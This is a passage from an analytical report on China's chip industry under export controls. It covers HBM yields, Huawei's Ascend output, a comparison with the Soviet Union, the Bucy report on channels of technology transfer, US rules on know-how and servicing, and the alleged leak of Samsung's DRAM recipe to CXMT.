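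Losses compound as layers are stacked, so the yield gap between CXMT and SK Hynix is wider than the difference in their skill at each step. If all the losses came equally from eight layers, CXMT would succeed with about 84 per cent of layers and SK Hynix with about 96 per cent (0.84⁸ ≈ 25 per cent of stacks; 0.96⁸ ≈ 72 per cent). A moderate improvement in each layer could therefore almost triple CXMT's output of usable stacks. Compounding also explains why a company that makes ordinary memory well can still struggle with HBM.

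Huawei has coped by using several kinds of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

| Memory | Ascend model | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile and earlier smuggling | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of the chips have no HBM. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Ascend output would fall in 2026 if smuggling stopped. Their estimate that there would be enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was close. They also considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models, whereas Huawei used it in half of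 the chips it made.

Epoch AI's figure for smuggling is little more than a guess, because it rests on unexplained rises in two distributors' revenue. Prices are better evidence that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Popa reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, and that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and a fourth company raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026.

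### Materials and the upkeep of foreign machines

Much less is known about materials. Making a wafer at this level requires extremely pure silicon, gases and acids, and a photoresist matched to the lithography machine. Japanese companies dominate the supply of advanced photoresist, and Chinese firms are trying to replace them. MetaX describes its process as entirely domestic, but that may not cover every chemical used. No Chinese plant has reported a shortfall like the one at Yerevan, where Soviet metals apparently spoiled the output of a Japanese factory. But Chinese plants can still buy many foreign materials, so they have not yet had to rely entirely on domestic ones.

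Foreign machines need ongoing skilled maintenance and a supply of parts. A Soviet plant with a smuggled furnace could not ask the manufacturer for help. Chinese plants had service contracts for years, and many still have them for older production lines, although American rules now limit what American engineers may do for advanced ones. Patel and colleagues describe several ways around the controls on machines. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American restrictions about six months late, or not at all, and Chinese companies used the interval to order years' worth of equipment. Some restricted machines could reach China through third countries, and Swiss makers of components such as vacuum valves faced no comparable controls.

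There is no sign so far that a lack of parts has stopped SMIC's factories, which ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). However, that figure covers the whole company, and most of its lines make older chips with machines that are easier to maintain. A stockpile of parts also hides a shortage until the stock runs out.

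Huawei is also reverse engineering chipmaking machines. It has bought more than $9 billion of them, partly for its own factories and partly to take apart, and it set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign models. The Soviet electronics ministry did the same with an American memory tester. Copying a machine has the same limits as copying a chip, because a copyist can't tell from the parts how the maker polished a lens or adjusted a valve. But a copyist who also runs the original in a working factory can compare the copy with it every day.

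### China and the Soviet Union compared

| | Soviet Union | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Mostly copies of American chips | Mostly its own |
| Lag | Four to six years in microprocessors (CIA, 1985) | Three to four years in AI chips (Epoch AI) |
| Output | Perhaps 1/100 to 1/1,000 of non-Communist microprocessor shipments in 1983 | A quarter of Nvidia's AI chips, under 4% of their computing power |
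| Foreign machines | About 2,500 major ones in a decade, many smuggled | More than $30 billion of imports, mostly legal |
| Learning from foreigners | Short visits and journals | Equipment makers' training, hired engineers, years as customers of TSMC |
| Main buyers | Armed forces and ministries | Phone and computer makers, AI companies, foreign customers |
| Evidence on yield | Memoirs and intelligence estimates | Unnamed insiders, teardowns and models |

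The Soviet and Chinese lags are similar, but the industries are very different. Years after Angstrem made its first 64-kilobit memory chip, Soviet plants still could not mass-produce it. China's CXMT had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popa. Its plants process about 250,000 wafers or more a month. A plant that starts 20 wafers a week would need 20 weeks to run a 400-wafer trial of a new rinse, but CXMT processes that many wafers in little more than an hour.

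CXMT also hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron, and the leading American and Japanese equipment makers taught it parts of the process, according to Patel and colleagues. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had spent some 20 years at Texas Instruments. These transfers resemble the training at RCA that launched Taiwan's industry far more than they do Trutko's months of lectures at Stanford. Most of this knowledge had arrived before the controls began, and it cannot be taken back.

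Civilian demand is another large difference between China and the Soviet Union, whose plants had little to gain by meeting it. SMIC took in a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 per cent of it from China. It can spend this income on new production lines without waiting for a ministry to choose between chips and other projects. Chinese customs figures, quoted by the *Global Times*, show chip exports of $341 billion in the first ten months of the year, slightly more than double those of the same period a year earlier. Part of the increase must come from the worldwide rise in memory prices.

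The Chinese and Soviet cases are most alike for the most advanced chips. AI chip designers cut off from TSMC have almost no alternative to SMIC, which was raising its prices in August 2026. A captive market can make a supplier careless, as it did in the Soviet Union, where a computer factory that received bad chips could usually only complain. The danger is smaller in China because the customers are not fully captive. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei lost a prominent customer for that job and learned what it had to fix.

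In both the Soviet and Chinese cases, secrecy about yield leads outsiders to infer production from a chip's first appearance, or yield from a single good sample. Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate progress to investors and to conceal it from American officials, so it is hard to guess whether outside estimates are too high or too low.

SMIC's transfer of its process to another company could reveal more than any of these estimates. The STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, a rival Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. Both companies are in China and can buy much the same machines, and Hua Hong has permission to use the recipe. If Hua Hong still needs years to match SMIC's yield, the most likely cause will be unwritten knowledge, although SMIC didn't volunteer for the arrangement and may be slow to help. If it takes months,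 SMIC must have learned to write down most of its process.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

The case that the controls work starts from the gap between how many AI chips China makes and how many it could make with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for all the processor dies that Chinese factories could supply. Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips is 1.5 million. It expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Even the economist Liu Gang, an adviser quoted approvingly in the *Global Times*, says that China lags in advanced manufacturing and that clever designs are not enough if factories can't keep up.

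Progress in lithography has also been slow. Between its N+2 process in 2023 and N+3, SMIC shrank its basic logic cells by about 10 per cent in each direction, which fits about 22 per cent more into the same area. The STEEL Team and colleagues expect N+4 to bring a similar gain but to be harder to achieve than N+3, because more layers will need quadruple patterning. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. So far the gap isn't closing, as it should be if the controls had sped up Chinese learning in this part of production.

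People who think the controls backfire can also cite evidence from 2026. SMIC's third-quarter profits more than doubled from a year earlier. Huawei moved up its next Ascend chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Chinese chipmaking machines that hardly anyone would have bought when ASML's were freely available now have eager customers, and their makers can learn from how the machines perform in factories. Huawei and SMIC built their own design software after losing access to American programs. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst whom the *Global Times* often quotes, concludes that China will replace foreign chips whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules.

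Much of this would have happened without the export controls, because the AI boom has raised chip profits everywhere and the Chinese state was financing its chip industry long before October 2022. A road map is also only a plan. The argument about demand is more persuasive. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips buys Huawei's, and each order gives Huawei and its suppliers money and experience.

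That argument applies to the ban on selling finished AI chips, whereas most of the evidence for delay concerns memory and lithography machines. The ban on chips gives Chinese factories more customers, and the other controls limit how many chips those factories can make for them. One part of American policy may well speed up Chinese learning while another part slows it down. Restricting machines encourages Chinese toolmakers too, but a toolmaker needs years to replace a lithography machine, and its customers have to manage without the replacement until then. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls have reduced China's output of AI chips considerably. It is too early to tell how they will have affected its industry by the mid-2030s, when Chinese EUV machines might be working.

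### States without a large chip industry

Most countries under sanctions are in a far weaker position than China. Russia has capable designers, and until 2022 TSMC made processors such as the Baikal and the modern Elbrus for Russian companies. When Taiwan joined the sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine, those companies could no longer have their designs made there. The lithography machine from Zelenograd and Minsk, which prints lines 350 nanometres wide, cannot replace TSMC's production. Intel's Pentium II of 1997, made at that scale, had 7.5 million transistors on about 200 square millimetres. An Ascend 950 die probably has more than 20 billion, which would cover over half a square metre at the Pentium II's density.

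Iran has no commercial plant that could make even the Pentium, and investigators have found many Western chips in its drones. A drone needs only a few dozen ordinary chips, which a smuggler can carry in a suitcase, but a data centre for training AI models needs tens of thousands of the most advanced ones, with the cables, cooling and software to run them together. For the foreseeable future, Russia and Iran can get computing power on that scale only by buying or smuggling finished chips, or by renting time on computers in other countries.

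## Controlling the spread of know-how

In the 1970s, some American engineers and officials began to argue that export controls should guard the ability to make products more closely than the products themselves. Bought or smuggled chips eventually wear out, but a country that has learned to make chips can keep making them after its suppliers cut it off.

### Seventeen ways to pass on a technology

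The best-known version of the argument is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, who chaired the panel. Bucy was an executive at Texas Instruments, whose SN-51 chip Soviet engineers had spent much of the 1960s copying. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the subcommittee for chips, and other subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines and instruments.

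The panel ranked 17 ways in which a company can transfer technology to a foreign buyer, from the most to the least effective.

| Rank | Channel |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey plants; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with continuing contact; training |
| 6–10 | Process machines with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals |
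| 11–17 | Process machines alone; commercial visits; licences alone; product sales; undocumented proposals; sales literature; trade exhibits |

Transfer channels rank higher the more the seller teaches the buyer. Engineering documents come only seventh, below training. In a typical effective transfer, the buyer asks for specific information, tries it out, runs into new questions and asks again, often for several years. The panel thought that taking a product apart rarely showed how its maker currently designed or manufactured it.

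A machine matters most when it is the one special item a buyer still needs to complete a production line of otherwise ordinary machines. The panel called such machines "keystone" equipment. Computer-controlled process and test machines were often keystone equipment.

The panel wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and spend their time reviewing exports of teaching, training and keystone machines. It dismissed buyers' promises of civilian use because it expected them to use any machine that could make military parts for that purpose, whatever the contract said. A seller also cannot take know-how back. The panel did not expect to keep know-how from the Soviet bloc forever, but it wanted to preserve a lead, which is most valuable when a technology changes quickly.

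The panel based these conclusions on experience rather than measurement. It admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, although the four subcommittees had reached nearly the same order. Its industrial members also had an interest in the result, since their companies would gain from selling more products with less paperwork.

Soviet experience supports the panel's low ranking of product samples better than its high ranking of turnkey factories. Samples of the SN-51 did little to help Pulsar make it. But the Yerevan memory plant was a turnkey factory, the type of transfer the panel considered most effective, and it made very little in its first 18 months. The panel had said that active transfers work only if the buyer has a clear, adequately funded goal, competent people, and an industry that can supply parts and materials. It believed that the Soviet bloc met all three conditions. The Japanese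 handed over the Yerevan plant ten months later, and if the CIA was right about the metals, Soviet industry did not meet the condition on supplies.

### Objections at the time

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, warned in *Administration of Export Controls* (Fasick, 1979), a statement to a House subcommittee, that the Defense Department might be promising more than it could deliver. The new approach would work only if the other CoCom governments adopted it, and they revised their common list only every two or three years. The Defense Department expected to keep controlling some products because buyers could easily reverse engineer them, so it did not fully share the panel's doubts about the value of copying.

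The next difficulty was deciding which know-how was critical. The department's first list, published in October 1980, covered dozens of broad fields, including videodisc recording and polymer materials. Gustafson thought the whole Commerce Department would have been too small to enforce it. He also objected that such a list treats technology like a disease that anyone exposed to it will catch, whether or not they can use it.

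A later National Academies panel accepted much of Bucy's reasoning. Its *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) describes copying dense chips as generally unproductive. American companies had found that even their own foreign subsidiaries, with every process detail and machine available to them, needed great care and considerable time to duplicate a product in quantity. But the panel judged that the Soviet Union gained most through espionage, which export licences do not stop.

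### Rules on data, people and repairs

American rules now cover most of the channels that worried Bucy's panel. They define technology as the information needed to develop, make, use or repair a controlled item. A company counts as exporting technology if it sends a drawing, explains a setting over the telephone or lets a visitor inspect a machine closely enough to learn from it. Published information and ordinary university research are exempt.

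Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Chinese engineer on a work visa at a California toolmaker may therefore need a licence to see settings that colleagues adjust every day, although permanent residents do not need one. The rule protects know-how but burdens the companies that own it, because they hire many of their engineers from abroad.

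Bucy's panel had also worried that Americans might work as consultants for plants in Communist countries. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supplying or servicing equipment at advanced Chinese chip plants, even if the equipment was wholly foreign. The rule applied to plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days.

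The department has since changed the details. In October 2023 it exempted most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies, so the employer's own government now mainly decides what work an American at a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker may do. In December 2024 it replaced the 18-nanometre limit for DRAM with limits on the size and density of the memory cells. It also extended American controls to more foreign-made machines, but exempted countries with similar rules, including Japan and the Netherlands.

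Limits on servicing affect machines that China already owns. A toolmaker's engineer brings spare parts and software, but also knows which faults other customers have had and how they fixed them. A plant that loses this help has to find the same faults itself. The rule is weak because it depends on nationality, which can change. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule appeared, but by 2025 his company was describing him as Chinese.

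American law also has little power over a South Korean who leaves a South Korean company for a Chinese one. South Korea has to deal with such cases itself, and one of them has produced unusually detailed evidence of how a process recipe gets from one company to another.

### Twelve pages of notes

CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, started in 2016 with no DRAM process of its own. Samsung had just finished developing an 18-nanometre process, which cost 1.6 trillion won. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, five of them in custody, with passing that process to CXMT (Diep Anh, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*).

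Prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher about to join CXMT copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. His notes covered the machines, the order of the steps and ways to improve yield, according to *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*. They included gas flow ratios and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. These settings would not be visible on a finished chip.

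In August 2016, CXMT first tried to make 18-nanometre chips without the notes, using what its engineers remembered, according to prosecution documents described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*. Its plan, "Project Hefei", allegedly called for getting Samsung's recipe by September, finishing development by July 2017 and starting 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

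A former Samsung manager named Jeon told an appeal court that CXMT's first recipe was poor but improved after an engineer named Park arrived. His account appears in 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, a Korean article based on reporting by the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*. Investigators had found that Park copied process information onto 12 pages in September 2016. CXMT then quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

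Memory might not be enough. A team that remembers each of 615 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time will still get about six wrong, and one error can ruin every die. A DRAM wafer takes roughly three months to get through a factory, so finding six errors one at a time from finished wafers would take about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter because engineers can check many steps separately, but some faults appear only in the finished chip.

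The twelve pages of notes covered about 600 steps, which is about 50 to a page, or one line each. A line has room for a machine, a temperature and a gas flow, but hardly for the reasons behind them or the settings that Samsung had tried and rejected. Park could supply some of this himself because he had worked on the process at Samsung. Since Park and the notes arrived together, the case cannot show how useful either would have been alone.

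CXMT also used the recipe to decide what to buy. In 2018 the company ordered 1.5 trillion won worth of machines at once, enough to reach its target output, instead of buying a few and testing them first. Jeon, whose job at Samsung had been to estimate equipment costs, testified that nobody would take such a risk without a proven recipe. He said this made him "100%" certain that the recipe was Samsung's.

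Jeon's testimony warrants some caution. He denied the charges throughout his first trial and confessed only while appealing a seven-year sentence. 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, reports that an appeal court cut the sentence to five years in October 2026. Jeon based his certainty on the size of an order rather than a comparison of two recipes. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* reports testimony that the leak let CXMT skip years of research, but that testimony also came from Jeon, so it is not independent support.

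According to Chae, investigators searching a server in another case found stronger evidence, a file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Most of the other defendants say they did not know anyone had brought the recipe in illegally, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their own experience and memory. Park is still in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

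### What CXMT still had to learn

Even with the recipe, CXMT took years to reach mass production. It announced mass production of its first DRAM in 2019, according to 김 (2026), in *“메모리 1군 진입” 자신감… 5세대 D램 양산 공식화한 CXMT*. That was three years after Park allegedly copied his notes and about a year later than Project Hefei required. 채 dates mass production at 18 nanometres to 2023, seven years after the alleged copying. The two dates may refer to different versions of the process. If the later date is right, CXMT took as long as Soviet industry did with the SN-51, although CXMT's process was much harder.

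Unlike Pulsar, CXMT could hire people who had run the original process, offering at least twice their old salaries after tax, and could buy the same kinds of machines from the same suppliers. Controls on those machines in 2018 would probably have hurt CXMT more than the loss of Park's notes, because settings for a particular machine are of little use to a plant that cannot buy it.

A stolen recipe covers only one generation of chips, and Samsung went on to develop newer generations. But CXMT also advanced, and in September 2026 it announced mass production on its fifth DRAM platform. Bucy's panel had predicted this effect, arguing that a country that receives know-how gains competence it can use to make further advances.

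CXMT's next process will be a better test of that competence. It uses a layout called 4F², in which each memory cell takes up a third less area than in today's standard design. The company says its trial chips met their main targets on the wafer (권, 2026, *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*). Samsung and SK Hynix are working on the same layout, but neither has a mass-production recipe for anyone to copy. CXMT has not disclosed its yield or a date for volume production, so it may be able to make good samples but not yet produce the chips cheaply.

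### Files without a factory

In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for breaking sanctions by sharing chipmaking information with Russia. Russia cannot legally buy ASML's machines or their parts, and its own lithography is about three decades behind. Some of the information might help its engineers avoid a mistake, but most knowledge of an advanced machine is hard to use without the machine, its suppliers and people who have kept one running.

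Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American wartime bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb's design. The Soviet Union still had to build an entire nuclear industry and work out the processes again. Dennis says this took four years, slightly longer than the original project. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme, but makes it slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on. The Soviet bomb project was given priority over other uses of the country's resources, but Russian chipmaking has a much lower priority.

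### Engineers who change employers

An engineer who changes employers can also take a great deal of know-how along without copying any documents. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of processes at TSMC before he left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which began mass production at 14 nanometres two years later.

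In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which he said normally took at least ten. He was in a dispute with the board, so he had reason to stress his own importance, and he eventually stayed. SMIC had also started on its 14-nanometre process before he came. Still, the speed is hard to explain without people who had done similar work before. Liang added that his team had begun work on 5 and 3 nanometres but was waiting for an EUV machine. The machine never came, and although his experience could help SMIC get more out of its existing machines, it could not make up for the lack of EUV.

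Governments find it hard to control engineers' job moves without harming their own industries, because restrictions may also slow the spread of lessons among domestic companies. Courts can punish someone for taking a file, but they cannot easily separate an employer's secrets from an engineer's experience. The CXMT defendants rely on this difficulty. The judges who first sentenced Jeon counted it in his favour that Samsung might not have paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets.

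*Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor secrets while seeking work with Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip-design arm. One technology in the case was hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly to each other. The court held that its legal status depended on whether it had counted as an advanced technology at the time of the leak, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026). An official list can therefore be updated too slowly to cover a new technology, as well as being too long.

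In September 2026, South Korea widened its espionage law, which had punished spying only for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. The law now also covers spying for other foreign states and similar bodies, with a minimum sentence of three years. But the new offence protects state secrets, and it does not mention foreign companies or "national core technology", the legal category that includes Samsung's process (박, 2026, *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 '간첩'일까*). A bill before parliament would add both and raise the minimum to ten years.

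### Recipes inside machines and software

A modern process recipe is largely a computer file of instructions for each machine, and sensors record what the machine did. Toolmakers often supply their machines with starting recipes based on work with many customers. Software measures wafers after one step and adjusts the next.

Building process knowledge into machines and their recipes should make it easier to move, as happened with DNA copying once laboratories could buy a machine for it. But a government can stop a machine at the border more easily than it can stop an engineer. The buyer may also learn less, because a plant can make good wafers with a toolmaker's recipe without knowing why the recipe works. When the toolmaker withdraws, the plant may be unable to solve problems on its own.

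AI could carry this further. In an experiment published in 2023, Lam Research, an American toolmaker, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop an etching recipe on a simulated machine. The algorithms alone usually did worse than the best engineer. But when the engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the cost of developing the recipe fell by about half. The algorithms had no prior information about etching, so the result is weak evidence of what current AI models could do with a factory's records.

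If a trained model controlled a production process, its engineers might be unable to explain its settings, which would make the knowledge tacit in Polanyi's sense, but a thief could still copy the model in minutes. The copy might fail in another plant, because the model would be fitted to the particular machines it was trained on.

Companies have not published figures from 2025 or 2026 comparing how long the same process takes to transfer with and without such software, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The CXMT case suggests that a few pages can greatly help people who already understand them, but those pages date from 2016, before the current AI systems existed. CXMT's low HBM3E yield in October 2026 suggests that know-how can remain hard to acquire even for a company with experienced engineers, large revenues and a working DRAM process. But CXMT also faced controls on machines, so the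 low yield could reflect missing equipment as much as missing know-how.
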